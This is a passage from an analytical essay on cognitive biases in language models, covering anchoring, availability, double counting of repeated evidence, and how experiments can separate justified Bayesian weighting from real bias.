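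Zhu and colleagues predicted people's choices between gambles from the model's representations, using a statistical formula fitted to human data. The model did not make the choices itself. Still, it developed the distortions without any examples of human reasoning, which is the best evidence that models can come to resemble people without copying them.

This helps Thorstad answer the charge of copying, but it doesn't show that the shared pattern is reasonable. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people may depart from rational choice largely because they miscalculate expected values. If so, people and models resemble each other because they make similar errors on a similar task.

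Models could also learn a mistake from examples of good reasoning. In *Humans in Humans Out*, Koralus and Wang-Maścianica (2023) describe a hand of cards that contains at least an ace and a queen, or at least a king and a jack. When told that the hand contains an ace, most people conclude that it also contains a queen. But it could contain an ace, a king and a jack without a queen. Koralus and Wang-Maścianica think that people treat the first statement as a question about which pair is in the hand, and the ace as the answer. The same habit produces many correct inferences, so a model could learn it from text that contains few fallacies.

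They tested this idea on 61 problems. The share on which models produced a predicted human fallacy rose from 18% for GPT-3 to 34% for GPT-4. When they instead asked whether the fallacious conclusion followed, the share rose only from 18% to 20%. These models are too old to show current trends, but the explanation does not depend on the trend. If the explanation is right, the general habit may be sensible even though the conclusion about the queen is still wrong.

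### Limited resources as an excuse

Some researchers defend models on resource-rational grounds. Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026), in *Bias by Necessity*, argue that certain biases are unavoidable in systems that process text in order. In most language models, the computation at each word can use earlier words but not later ones, so early words can influence everything that follows. Wu and colleagues conclude that an anchor placed before a question always has some influence on the estimate:

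I(ŷ; a | q) > 0

Here ŷ is the estimate, a is the anchor and q is the question. The left side measures how much information the estimate carries about the anchor once we know the question. It is positive whenever the anchor has any influence, whether that is more or less than the evidence justifies, so the theorem concerns anchoring effects rather than anchoring bias. Even an unavoidable influence is resource-rational only if it comes from the best available balance of accuracy and effort, and the theorem doesn't address whether it does.

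The size of the influence is also in doubt. Wu and colleagues estimate that it is at least 3.2 nats (a unit of information) in a typical model. But their experiment on models used two anchors for each question, and learning which one appeared gives at most ln 2, or 0.69, nats, so the estimate can't be right for that experiment. Jhang's results also suggest that a random number's influence can be close to zero in practice.

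Wu and colleagues have better evidence that limited resources matter in people. Anchors affected their participants more when presented before the background information than after it, and this difference was smaller in people with more working memory. Kraishan found no comparable benefit in language models. Those trained to reason at length were no less biased than other models from the same families.

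### What a bias score leaves out

A tendency that counts as a bias can also help a system perform well overall. Thorstad therefore argues that no single bias score is enough to determine how good a system's judgment is, and he lists several trade-offs between avoiding bias and other goals.

One of them concerns bias in the neutral statistical sense. The average squared error of an estimate has two parts:

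average squared error = bias² + variance

Variance measures how much the estimates scatter from one sample to the next. Bias and variance together explain the earlier results for coin tosses. When the coin lands heads 60% of the time, the cautious estimate has a bias of −0.05, which adds only 0.0025 to the error, while its variance is 0.018 lower than the unbiased estimate's. When the coin lands heads 90% of the time, the bias adds 0.04 to the error, far more than the lower variance removes.

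Accuracy can also conflict with coherence. Suppose the probability of rain tomorrow is 70%. One forecaster gives rain 68% and no rain 36%, which is incoherent because the figures add up to 104%. Another gives each 50%, which is coherent but much less accurate. A test that only checked whether the figures added up to 100% would favour the less accurate forecaster.

A critic could reply that lowering the incoherent figures to 66% and 34% would make them coherent and slightly more accurate overall. That is easy with two probabilities, but making thousands of related judgments consistent takes a lot of calculation. A forecaster with limited time may do better to improve the individual judgments and tolerate some inconsistency among them.

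Thorstad suggests that if errors come from constraints like these, easing the constraints, for example with better data or more computing power, may help more than subtle changes to how people present a problem. He also recommends testing systems in the settings where people plan to use them, because a laboratory result shows only that a system can produce a bias, not that it often will.

A trade-off excuses an error only if avoiding the error would have made the model worse at something else. In Jhang's experiment, the models that random anchors hardly affected were also the more capable ones, so there is little sign that avoiding this error makes a model worse in other ways.

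## A third view: sound learning from samples that mislead

On Thorstad's account, a model that draws sensible conclusions from unrepresentative text is not biased, however wrong its answers are. A third view treats this case as the main problem: a model can learn faithfully from its data and still judge badly because it doesn't correct for how the data came about. For example, someone who surveys only gym members may calculate their average amount of exercise correctly and still overestimate how much the whole town exercises.

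### Metacognitive myopia

The psychologist Klaus Fiedler developed this idea in research on people. In 2012 he wrote that people use even large amounts of information fairly accurately, but are "naïve and almost blind regarding the history and validity of the stimulus data". He called this metacognitive myopia, which involves a lack of both monitoring (checking whether information is sound) and control (acting on the result, for example by discarding what an unreliable witness said). Fiedler's explanation doesn't depend on people being lazy or short of mental capacity, so trying harder would not necessarily help.

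Scholten, Rebholz and Hütter (2024), in *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models*, argue that language models have the same weakness, and list five symptoms:

- Text from invalid sources influences the model along with everything else.
- Repeated information counts as new information.
- The model neglects base rates, because it overlooks how a prompt or a method of collection restricted the examples.
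- Options that appear more often in the data get an advantage for that reason alone.
- The model confuses levels of aggregation, for example by applying a trend across all regions to regions within one country, where the trend may be the reverse.

Scholten and colleagues support the list with arguments and other people's findings rather than their own experiments, and some of their examples are weak. For instance, they suggest that a model asked about the popularity of Renaissance painters may favour Leonardo da Vinci because so much text is about him. But how much people write about a painter is good evidence of popularity, and would mislead only if the question were about artistic merit.

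Their example of repetition is better. Imagine three collections of text about military spending that all contain the same four arguments for raising it and the same two against. Four more arguments against appear in only one collection each. A reader who counts each argument once finds four in favour and six against. A model that counts every appearance gets twelve in favour (4 × 3) and ten against (2 × 3 + 4), so the copies reverse the balance. Scholten and colleagues cite an estimate that only 33% of online news articles are original, so the problem may be common.

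### Can models discount copies?

Repetition can be evidence, because several people may have reached the same conclusion independently. Suppose two possibilities are equally likely, and each report of which one is true has a 65% chance of being right. One report makes the possibility it supports 65% likely. Three independent reports that agree make it about 86% likely, because each multiplies the odds by 65/35. Three copies of one report should leave the probability at 65%.

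Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, tested whether models make this distinction. They gave models six reports, three from each of two sources, and described exactly how the reports arose, so that Bayes' rule determined the right answer. When a source's three reports were always identical, Claude Haiku 5.5, with its reasoning mode off, weighted them like about 2.9 independent reports. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost exact. For example, where three partly dependent reports were worth 1.70 independent ones, both models gave them a weight of 1.70. Language models can therefore avoid double counting, at least when the prompt explains how the reports depend on one another.

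In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models conflicting tables of facts about fictional people, places and products. Most of the models preferred a table from a government body to one from a social media user. When the user's table appeared twice under the same username, all 13 switched to the user's version, and the repetition shifted their preference by 30 percentage points on average. When two different users endorsed a single table, the shift was only 6 points. The second user's endorsement should have had the larger effect, because it may add evidence and a repeated copy can't. However, these models date from 2024 and 2025, and they had to answer without any reasoning.

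Scholten and colleagues claim that neural networks lack both monitoring and control, but later experiments suggest that control is the larger problem. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) found that all the models could identify the more reliable sources when asked directly. Yet when the only relevant document was untrustworthy, every model relied on it more than 35% of the time, despite instructions to ignore such documents. This gap between knowledge and behavior was smaller in reasoning models such as o3. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) found a wider gap on logic problems. Models that correctly rejected a proposed answer when checking it still adopted it in 93% to 100% of cases when solving the problem.

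### Proposed remedies

Scholten and colleagues want developers to build monitoring and control into models. For example, they suggest storing information about how reliable each source is alongside the text, so that a model becomes less likely to reproduce claims from poor sources. They admit it is unclear how anyone could rate so many sources in advance.

Researchers tried a simpler version in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025). They put each document's web address in front of it during pretraining, and the models learned faster. Tests with scrambled addresses suggested that the main benefit came from grouping documents by source, which doesn't require knowing whether a source is good. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) also found that addresses sped up training, but scores for a document's educational quality made no noticeable difference. Faster training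 isn't evidence that a model discounts bad sources, but a model that can tell sources apart has at least some of the information it would need to do so.

Fine-tuning can reduce the effect of repetition. Schuster and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice. This training, combined with a prompt about credibility, cut the effect of repetition in conflicts between government and social media sources from 33.2 to 7.2 percentage points. Merely telling models that repetition should not influence them helped, but usually not enough.

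Simple rules can also make answers less accurate. Shao and colleagues instructed models to use only the earliest report from each source. Opus 5.5 and Sol did so even when the reports were independent, which discarded good evidence. Their answers were almost exact without the instruction but typically about 21 percentage points off with it.

### Good predictors of human error

A sample can also mislead because the people who produced it were wrong. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) lists three root causes of cognitive biases in models: human errors in the pretraining text, model architecture, and training on human feedback. If a model's task is to predict text, reproducing the human errors in that text is part of doing the task well.

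Consider again whether more English words begin with *k* or have it as their third letter. Suppose that 70% of the people who discuss this in the training text give the wrong answer, and let q be the probability that the model assigns to that answer. In pretraining, the penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text that actually followed. The average penalty on this question is therefore:

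−0.7 × ln(q) − 0.3 × ln(1 − q)

The average penalty is lowest, at 0.61, when q is 0.7. A model that gave the correct answer 99% probability would have an average penalty of 3.23, and further training would push it back towards the human error, even though this would make its advice worse.

In an older experiment, reported in *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models: A Survey and Mitigation Experiments*, Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima (2024) asked GPT-3.5 to choose the better of two chatbot responses. They ran each comparison twice, telling the model once that most people preferred one response and once that most people preferred the other. GPT-3.5 followed the supposed majority both times in 52% of comparisons. When the prompt also asked it to answer as most people would, the share rose to 96%. Following the majority is correct if the task is to predict what most people prefer, but it is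 poorly supported if the task is to judge quality, because the majority's opinion is then at most one piece of evidence.

A model that imitates human errors may still have learned the correct answers. Training text also includes textbooks that explain these errors, so a good predictor has to learn the error, the correction and the kinds of text in which each appears. Fine-tuning may then make the model answer more like a textbook, so the argument from imitation applies most directly to models that have only been pretrained.

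### One prior, two populations

Even text without errors can produce a prior that doesn't suit the people who use the model. Scholten and colleagues give the example of programming forums, where experts post the solutions they know, but people rarely reply "I don't know" to questions nobody can answer. Training data from forums therefore contains many confident solutions and few admissions of ignorance, which may help explain why models sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist.

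Suppose that a suitable package exists for 90% of the forum questions that received answers. People often turn to a chatbot after a search has failed, so suppose that a suitable package exists for only 30% of the questions they ask it. The model now recalls a plausible package name, which is twice as likely to happen if there is a suitable package as if there isn't. Bayes' rule gives very different results for the two populations:

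| Population | Prior odds that a package exists | Odds after recalling a name | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered forum questions | 9 to 1 | 18 to 1 | 95% |
| Questions to the chatbot | 3 to 7 | 6 to 7 | 46% |

A model that relies on the forum's base rate will confidently recommend a package that probably doesn't exist. Its calculation is correct, and its prior accurately describes the text it learned from. More text from the same forums would make the 90% figure more precise without bringing it closer to 30%.

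### Pretraining or fine-tuning?

If misleading samples cause a bias, researchers should be able to find the stage of training at which it appears. The evidence is clearest for social biases, such as a preference for stereotyped statements about a group. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined more than 780 versions of open models, saved at different points in training. They compared the probabilities the models gave to pairs of sentences, such as one describing Italy as full of lazy people and the same sentence with "diligent" instead of "lazy".

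In OLMo 2 1B, the preference for stereotypes grew most sharply in the first 7% of pretraining and changed little afterwards, even during fine-tuning. It tended to be stronger where the stereotyped words appeared together more often in the training text. We would expect this under the third view, since how often people write "lazy" near "Italy" is a fact about writing and poor evidence about Italians. The overall pattern of biases stayed similar across 25 mixtures of training text, although particular biases moved in different directions.

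The experiment in which Itzhak and colleagues swapped the fine-tuning data of OLMo and T5 also pointed to pretraining as a source of cognitive biases. They repeated each combination with three random seeds and measured how well the resulting models fell into groups, using a score that is near 0 when groups overlap and 1 when they are perfectly separate. Grouping the models by pretraining scored 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping by fine-tuning data and 0.014 for random groups. Pretraining was the better predictor, but 0.104 is still low, so it left much of the variation unexplained.

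Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They added misleading cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a user's remark that C is the answer or a fake earlier reply from the assistant. They then counted how often a model abandoned a correct answer for the one that the cue suggested, before and after fine-tuning:

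| Model | Answers changed before fine-tuning | Answers changed after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | about 5,950 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | about 5,220 |
| Mistral 7B | 95 | about 5,630 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 280 | about 7,150 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5,580 | about 3,680 |

These are counts, not rates, and a model that starts with fewer correct answers has fewer to abandon. But this is unlikely to explain a difference of more than 500 times in Llama. Qwen is the exception, perhaps because its pretraining data included text written by fine-tuned models. Gupta and colleagues could not test this explanation.

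The two studies are easier to reconcile than they seem because Itzhak and colleagues asked why fine-tuned models differ from one another, while Gupta and colleagues asked what changes when a model is fine-tuned. On one measure of how a conclusion's believability affects logical judgments, OLMo and T5 scored close to zero before fine-tuning (0.04 and −0.03). After their original fine-tuning they scored −0.32 and 0.50, and most versions fine-tuned on the other model's data had scores with the same sign as these. In this case fine-tuning seems to have brought out the effect, while pretraining largely determined its direction.

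Fine-tuning introduces a second sample that can mislead. Many developers train a reward model on people's ratings of answers and then use it to train the assistant. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) points out that if the raters' judgments are systematically biased, the reward model learns the bias and the assistant may reproduce or amplify it. The assistant would then have learned correctly which answers raters like, even though those answers are not always true.

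### Is the disagreement only about the word "rational"?

Part of the disagreement is about what "rational" means, so critics and defenders could agree on every fact about the forum and still describe the model differently. If being rational means believing what the available evidence supports, a model that relies on the forum's base rate is rational until it has reason to think its users' questions are different, but it is not rational if the word means being accurate about the questions at hand. Kelly and his reviewer disagreed over the same choice of norm when they judged people who thought the sun went round the earth.

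The third view adds something substantive when a model has information about where its evidence came from. Once a report exists, a copy of it is equally likely to appear whether the report is true or false, so the copy should not change the odds that the report is true. If a model's input shows that both tables came from the same user, and the model still counts them as independent evidence, it has made a reasoning error that a misleading sample can't explain.

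Pretraining is different because most documents come without a reliable record of their origin. A model can't correct for a skew that its data doesn't reveal, and reasoning for longer won't supply the missing information. Developers who choose the data or know how people use the model are better placed to correct it.

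## What an experiment must show to tell the two apart

A model's answer moves towards an anchor whether the model relies on it too heavily or gives it exactly the right weight, yet many experiments measure only the movement. *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) gave GPT models a high or a low hint and called their answers biased if they were significantly higher after the high hint than after the low one. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) asked models for an estimate, with and without first asking them to compare it with a number, and counted any difference as anchoring.

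By these criteria, anyone who learns something from a hint counts as biased. Testing for statistical significance doesn't help, because with enough answers a test will detect even the small shift that a weak but real hint justifies. A model that wrongly ignored an excellent hint would count as unbiased.

### How large a shift is justified

We can treat the anchor as a noisy report of the true value. Suppose a reasoner's best estimate before seeing the anchor is m, with uncertainty that follows a bell curve of standard deviation σ. The anchor, a, equals the true value plus a random error with standard deviation s. Bayes' rule then weights each figure by its precision, which is one divided by its variance:

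estimate = (m/σ² + a/s²) / (1/σ² + 1/s²)

Multiplying the top and bottom by σ²s² and rearranging gives:

estimate = m + w(a − m), where w = σ² / (σ² + s²)

The justified weight, w, is how far the reasoner should move toward the anchor, as a fraction of the distance to it. *Normative and neural network models of multisensory integration* (2026) explains that perception researchers use the same rule for combining visual cues with cues from the sense of balance.

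Suppose the prior estimate is 40, with σ = 10, and the anchor is 65:

| Anchor | s | w | Justified estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A report as accurate as the reasoner's own knowledge | 10 | 0.5 | 52.5 |
| A much less accurate report | 30 | 0.1 | 42.5 |
| A random number | unlimited | 0 | 40 |

An answer of 52.5 is therefore exactly right in the first case, a shift five times too large in the second, and unjustified in the third. An answer of 42.5 would reflect too little weight on the accurate report.

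The formula assumes that the anchor is a report about the quantity. A similar problem arises in perception when two senses disagree so much that they may be responding to different objects, and some models first estimate the probability that the two signals have a common source. Suppose the reasoner thinks the anchor is equally likely to be a report with s = 10 or a random draw from 0 to 100. An anchor of 45 then justifies an estimate of 41.8, and an anchor of 65 justifies 44.6. But an anchor of 90 justifies only 40.1, because a number so far from 40 is almost certainly random. So the justified shift can shrink as the anchor becomes more extreme.

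### The anchoring index

Experimenters usually compare the answers given after a high anchor, H, and a low anchor, L. If the reasoner gives both the same weight, the estimates are m + w(H − m) and m + w(L − m). Subtracting the second from the first leaves w(H − L), so:

anchoring index = (difference between estimates) / (difference between anchors) = w

The starting estimate cancels out, so the index measures the weight given to the anchor even when that estimate is unknown. *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (Jacowitz and Kahneman, 1995) introduced the index. The study set its anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of estimates from a separate group that had seen no anchor, so the anchors were comparably extreme on every question.

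For Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune, the index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or about 0.36. That would have been the right weight for a report whose error was about 1.3 times as large as the participants' own uncertainty. But the participants had watched the wheel spin, so they should have given its number no weight.

The index gives the weight that people or models actually used. To show whether that weight was justified, an experiment needs:

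- a prior measured independently of the anchored answers
- evidence of known reliability, which the experimenter varies
- an anchor that the prompt declares to be random
- evidence about the process as well as the output
- test questions like those the model will meet in actual use

### Some prior fits almost any behaviour

Without an independent measurement, a defender can work backwards from the answers to a prior that would make them rational. Any index between 0 and 1 is correct for some value of σ. If s is 30, for example, an index of 0.36 is correct for a reasoner with σ of about 23, and an index of 0.9 is correct for one with σ of 90. The psychologists Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis called such explanations "Bayesian just-so stories" in the title of a 2012 paper.

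Thorstad cites Bowers and Davis for a different objection, that people may be unable to do the calculations Bayesian theories require. He replies that language models have more computing power. That may be true, but it doesn't address the objection that these theories can fit any result.

Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025) faced this problem in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, when they asked nine models to estimate lengths, distances and durations. Suppose a model's estimates always equal 0.6 times the true value plus 16. A Bayesian reasoner with a prior estimate of 40 and a weight of 0.6 on the evidence would give the same answers, but so would a crude rule that pulls every estimate towards 40.

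Ma and colleagues therefore did not count a good fit as evidence of Bayesian reasoning. They changed the conditions, for example by blurring the images, and checked whether the models relied more on their priors, as they should when the evidence gets worse. The test was lenient because a model got full marks for any change in the right direction, and even for no change.

The simplest way to measure a prior independently is to ask the question without an anchor. Jhang did this, but a single answer shows only the centre of the prior, and the justified weight on the anchor depends on the prior's spread. Jacowitz and Kahneman used a separate group to measure a spread, but it was the spread of answers between people. If everyone makes the same wild guess, that spread will be small even though each person is very unsure. Repeated answers from one model can likewise vary little even when its prior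 is wide.

A model may also be wrong about how much it knows. Suppose its stated uncertainty is σ = 3 but its errors are typically about 10. If it receives a report with s = 10, it should give the report a weight of only 0.08 based on its stated uncertainty, but 0.5 based on its actual errors. Owusu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models did resist anchors when they were confidently wrong. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) calculated ideal weights from the errors that models made when they had only one source of information. This tests a model against its actual accuracy, whereas weights based on its stated confidence would test only whether it is consistent with itself.

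### Known reliability and random numbers

For Bose's invented commodities, the justified weight was close to 1 if the number was a report of any kind, so a model that copied numbers would have looked the same as one that weighed evidence well. An experiment can separate them by keeping the question and the number fixed while changing how reliable the number is. With σ = 10, raising s from 10 to 30 should reduce the index from 0.5 to 0.1 for a model that weighs evidence well, whereas a model that copies would not change its answer.

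The prompt also needs to establish how reliable the number is, which a label like "expert" doesn't do. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) attributed identical opinions to human experts, friends or other language models, and found that models followed the experts most. It interpreted the shifts in the models' answers as sensitivity to framing because the opinions were uninformative on average. But unless the prompt reveals the experts' poor record, there is good reason to expect experts to know more. It would be clearer to state the source's record, for example that the errors in its past estimates had a standard deviation of 10.

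Jhang's "reliable reference source" has the same weakness. Its anchors were also wrong, at either 1.5 times or two-thirds of the true value, so a model that knew the answer could reasonably ignore them, as Jhang acknowledges.

Using a number declared to be random avoids most of these difficulties, because a consistent shift towards it is irrational for any value of σ. But the prompt has to make clear that the number is random. If the question is only whether a quantity is more or less than 65, a cooperative reader may take 65 as a hint.

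Passing this test doesn't show that a model uses informative numbers well. Jhang therefore also subtracts the index for random numbers from the index for the same numbers attributed to a reliable source. The difference needs to be read alongside the two indices, because a model with indices of 0.8 for the reliable source and 0.3 for random numbers distinguishes between them, but random numbers still influence it.

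### Evidence about the process

The same average can come from different ways of reasoning. In the example with an anchor of 65 and s = 10, a model could reach an average of 52.5 by blending the anchor with its prior every time, or by answering 40 half the time and 65 the other half. The index would be 0.5 in both cases, but the average squared error would be 50 for the blend and about 206 for the alternation. Experimenters can detect this difference by looking at the individual answers.

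Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, compared such possibilities. They gave models an image and a passage that supported different answers, and made each source less reliable by blurring the image or replacing words in the passage. They also measured which answer the models preferred with neither source and with only one. They fitted several rules to cases in which at most one source was degraded, then used those rules to predict the models' preferences when both sources were degraded. A rule that blended the sources predicted these preferences better than one that followed whichever source was stronger. Because they measured the prior separately and tested the predictions on new conditions, Barua and colleagues could not simply adjust the prior to fit the results.

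Other researchers study how the prompt affects the model's calculations. Valencia-Clavijo divided each prompt into four parts, one of which was the anchor, and scored the possible answers with all 16 combinations of parts present or missing. He used these scores to calculate how much including the anchor changed the probability of each answer on average. These effects did not always match the shifts in the models' estimates. Owusu and colleagues traced the anchor's influence through the models' internal connections.

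Evidence from inside a model can show that an anchor affected an answer and where in the model this happened, but it can't by itself show that the effect was too large, because a justified influence also has to pass through the model's internal connections. Such evidence matters most for claims about how a model reached its answer. For example, Thorstad points out that Jones and Steinhardt sometimes wrote as if Codex started from the anchor and adjusted away from it, although they had only measured its output.

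A model's written explanation is weaker evidence. When gpt-oss-120B agreed with a group's wrong answer, it sometimes stated the correct answer first and then wrote that it was following the consensus. Bose treats this text as a generated explanation. It counts against a simple misreading of the task, but it doesn't show how the model produced its answer.

Changing the question can also help tell the two apart. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested whether models favoured sources with specious figures merely because the figures shifted their estimates. In one version of the experiment, the models only named the source they would rely on most, so there was no estimate for the figures to shift.

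### Tests that resemble actual use

A rule that does badly in a laboratory may work well elsewhere. Suppose a model can't distinguish reports from random numbers and always moves halfway towards whatever number it sees. With a prior of 40 and σ = 10, its average squared error is 50 when the number is a report with s = 10, and about 333 when it is a random draw from 0 to 100. Ignoring every number gives an error of 100. The rule would therefore do much worse than ignoring the numbers in an experiment that used only random ones. But if nine in ten numbers in real prompts were reports and the rest were random, its average error would be about 78. The rule does better than ignoring every number as long as fewer than about 18% of them are random.

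This defence applies only when the model can't distinguish the reports from the random numbers. If the prompt identifies the random numbers, a model that ignored them and used only the reports would have an average error of 55.

Famous questions are also unrepresentative, because a model may have read about the experiment. For this reason, Valencia-Clavijo left the original question about African countries out of the overall results. Less obvious choices can lead to different conclusions too. To demonstrate this, *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) created 2,430 versions of one anchoring experiment by combining nine models with different instructions, questions, anchor distances, ways of presenting the anchor and rules for outliers. Some of these choices also change the right answer, since a number mentioned in passing may carry less information than one in the question.

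*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examines a realistic case in which a model grades work after seeing an earlier score. The earlier score is usually informative, so moving towards it may make the new score more accurate. But the move can also make the average of the two scores less accurate. Suppose two judges make independent errors of equal size. Averaging their scores halves the error variance. If the second judge first moves halfway towards the first score, the variance falls only to five-eighths of a single judge's, because the first judge's opinion now counts three times as much as the second's. Whether the shift is reasonable can therefore depend on whether the second score will be used alone or as an independent opinion.

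### What debiasing can show

Researchers often try to remove an apparent bias by changing the prompt or training the model further. If the anchor's influence shrinks, this shows that the influence was avoidable, but doesn't show that it was excessive. Someone who should have answered 52.5 and is persuaded to answer 42.5 has become less anchored and less accurate. Jhang found a similar pattern on probability problems. When models answered on smaller numerical scales, they repeated percentages from the prompt much less often, but their answers were further from what Bayes' rule required.

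When training improves a model's answers, it can do so by revealing an ability the model already had or by creating a new one. After a little training on a logic puzzle, Chinchilla gave more of the answers that formal logic requires. Thorstad concludes that the model could already understand the logical reading of the puzzle but had not been using it. That is plausible, though the training may have taught the model to recognise the answers that the experimenters wanted.

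A failed attempt to debias a model is also ambiguous. Thorstad suggests that it weakly supports the view that there was no bias, since attempts to push a sound reasoner in the wrong direction might well fail. But a deeply ingrained error would also resist correction. Failure is more informative when the anchor is random and the model has been told so, because we then already know that the model is making an error, and the failure shows that the error is hard to correct.

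A remedy may also work on one model and harm another. When Jhang asked models for five weighted estimates instead of one, Qwen3-8B's index for random numbers fell from about 0.95 to 0.34, but gpt-oss-120B's rose from 0.04 to 0.20. A fair test of any remedy would include accurate reports as well as random numbers, since a model that ignored both would score perfectly on the random numbers but fail to use the information in the reports.

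## Availability: common answers and remembered examples

Someone who uses the availability heuristic may rely on objective or subjective availability. Objective availability is what information they retrieve or have stored, how much of it there is, and how long retrieval takes. Subjective availability is how easy retrieval feels.

In Tversky and Kahneman's famous-names experiment of 1973, participants heard lists of 39 names, such as 19 famous women and 20 less famous men. Most wrongly judged the famous group to be larger. Other participants, asked to write down the names they remembered, recalled on average 12.3 of the 19 famous names and 8.4 of the 20 others. The experiment could not show whether the people who misjudged the lists relied on how many famous names they remembered or on how easily those names came to mind.

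Relying on the number recalled is often sensible, as Thorstad argues in *Cognitive bias in large language models*. The mistake is to ignore the effect of fame on memory. Participants recalled about 65% of the famous names and 42% of the others. Someone who knew these rates could divide the number recalled from each group by its rate to recover the true totals of 19 and 20. Nobody knows their own recall rates so precisely, but most people know that famous names are easier to remember.

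In 1991 the psychologist Norbert Schwarz and his colleagues compared the effects of the two kinds of availability. They asked people to recall either six occasions on which they had behaved assertively, which is easy, or twelve, which is hard, and then to rate their own assertiveness. The people who recalled twelve had produced more evidence that they were assertive, yet they rated themselves as less assertive than the others did. Huang and colleagues cite this work as showing that how easy recall feels matters as well as what is recalled. That feeling is often informative, since examples of rare things are hard to find, but here the difficulty came from the number the experimenters asked for.

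### Can retrieval feel easy to a model?

Nobody knows whether language models feel anything, so it is unclear whether they can have subjective availability in the full sense. An easier question is whether the retrieval process affects a model's judgments in a way that the retrieved content doesn't explain.

Most language models predict the next word only from the text so far, so unlike people, they have no separate memory of having struggled to write a list. If a model writes twelve examples and we paste the same text into a new session, it will give the same probabilities for what comes next in both sessions. It might still be able to work out from the text that such a list was hard to produce.

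A model could therefore still behave like Schwarz's participants and give a lower estimate after twelve examples than after six. More evidence alone could not explain that, but imitation of people might. The main studies of availability in language models instead varied how common an answer was in training, or what the prompt contained, so they concern objective availability. To establish a bias, they need to show that the model misused relevant information or relied on irrelevant information.

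### A classifier that favours the commonest label

In *Mind the Biases*, Lin and Ng (2023) tested BERT-base, a small model from 2018, on sentences from medical texts that mention two drugs. The model had to give each sentence one of five labels. Four are for types of interaction: Mechanism (how one drug affects the other), Effect (what happens as a result), Advice (a recommendation about the combination) and Int (any other interaction). The fifth, Negative, means that the sentence describes no interaction, and it is the correct label for 85.2% of the sentences.

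After fine-tuning the model on up to 25,296 labelled sentences, Lin and Ng gave it 100 sentences in which they had replaced the medical terms with "N/A". They argued that an unbiased model could only guess at random when a prompt had no content, and so would use each label 20% of the time. For each label, they measured the distance from that figure:

availability bias score = |share of prompts given the label − 20%|

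The vertical bars mean that the score ignores whether the share is above or below 20%. A model that always answered Negative would score 80 for that label. The model trained on all the data scored 52.0, so it called 72% of the prompts Negative. We can also work out the shares for the other labels, because the five have to add up to 100%:

| Label | Share of the data | Share of the "N/A" prompts given this label |
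|---|---|---|
| Negative | 85.2% | 72.0% |
| Effect | 6.2% | 8.3% |
| Mechanism | 4.9% | 3.3% |
| Advice | 3.1% | 11.7% |
| Int | 0.6% | 4.7% |

Thorstad replies that when a sentence contains no useful information, the model should rely on how common each label was in training. Always choosing the most likely label would be correct for 85.2% of ordinary sentences and would score 80. Choosing labels at random in proportion to their base rates would be correct 73.3% of the time and would score 65.2. Guessing uniformly, which Lin and Ng call unbiased, would be correct only 20% of the time. Since the model scored below 65.2, Thorstad concludes that it relied on its prior knowledge too little, if anything.

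He also objects that the uniform guess depends on the number of labels. If the people who labelled the data had used a single label for all interactions, an "unbiased" model would have to answer Negative 50% of the time instead of 20%, even though the drugs and sentences would be the same. The model's 72% would then give a score of 22 instead of 52, while the base rate of Negative sentences would still be 85.2%.

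This is a good objection to the scoring rule, and it applies to any test that counts equal use of the labels as unbiased.

### More training data did not steadily raise the score

Two details of Thorstad's account need correcting. He says that Lin and Ng trained GPT-3, but they trained BERT-base and used GPT-3 only to write paraphrases for a separate test of framing. He also says that the score increased with the amount of training data. In fact it rose, fell by almost half and then rose again:

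| Training examples | Score for Negative | Share called Negative | Success at finding interactions in ordinary sentences (F1, out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26.3 | 46.3% | 5.0 |
| 100 | 77.7 | 97.7% | 12.4 |
| 1,000 | 39.7 | 59.7% | 56.2 |
| 10,000 | 47.0 | 67.0% | 74.6 |
| 25,296 | 52.0 | 72.0% | 80.4 |

After ten examples, the model's most frequent answer was Effect, at 53.7%. After 100 examples, it labeled almost everything Negative and found few real interactions. The score then dropped as the model learned to use the sentences, as we would expect of a reasoner who relies on base rates only when the other evidence is hard to interpret. The reason the score later rose again is less clear.

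Thorstad explains the supposed increase by arguing that larger samples rightly made the model more confident that Negative sentences are common. But the share of Negative labels in a random sample of 100 sentences would already be within about seven percentage points of the true share 95% of the time, so thousands more examples should have changed that estimate very little. His main defence doesn't depend on the trend, however, because it would apply to a model trained on any reasonably large sample.

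### The prompts still contained evidence

A more serious problem for both the accusation and the defence is that Lin and Ng replaced only the medical terms, so the prompts kept other informative words. In their example, one drug "competes with" something whose name is missing, which suggests an interaction. The model also used the label Advice for 11.7% of the prompts, nearly four times that label's share of the data, possibly because ordinary words such as "should" and "recommended" make advice easy to recognise.

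Lin and Ng also took 20 sentences from each of the five classes, so 80 of the 100 prompts came from sentences that described interactions. A model that identified every class correctly from the remaining words would have used each label 20 times and scored 0, while one that ignored those words and relied on the base rates would have scored 80. The actual score was 52.0, and we can't say whether that was too high or too low without knowing how informative the remaining words were. Thorstad's suggestion that the model relied too little on its prior is therefore as uncertain as the claim that it relied too much.

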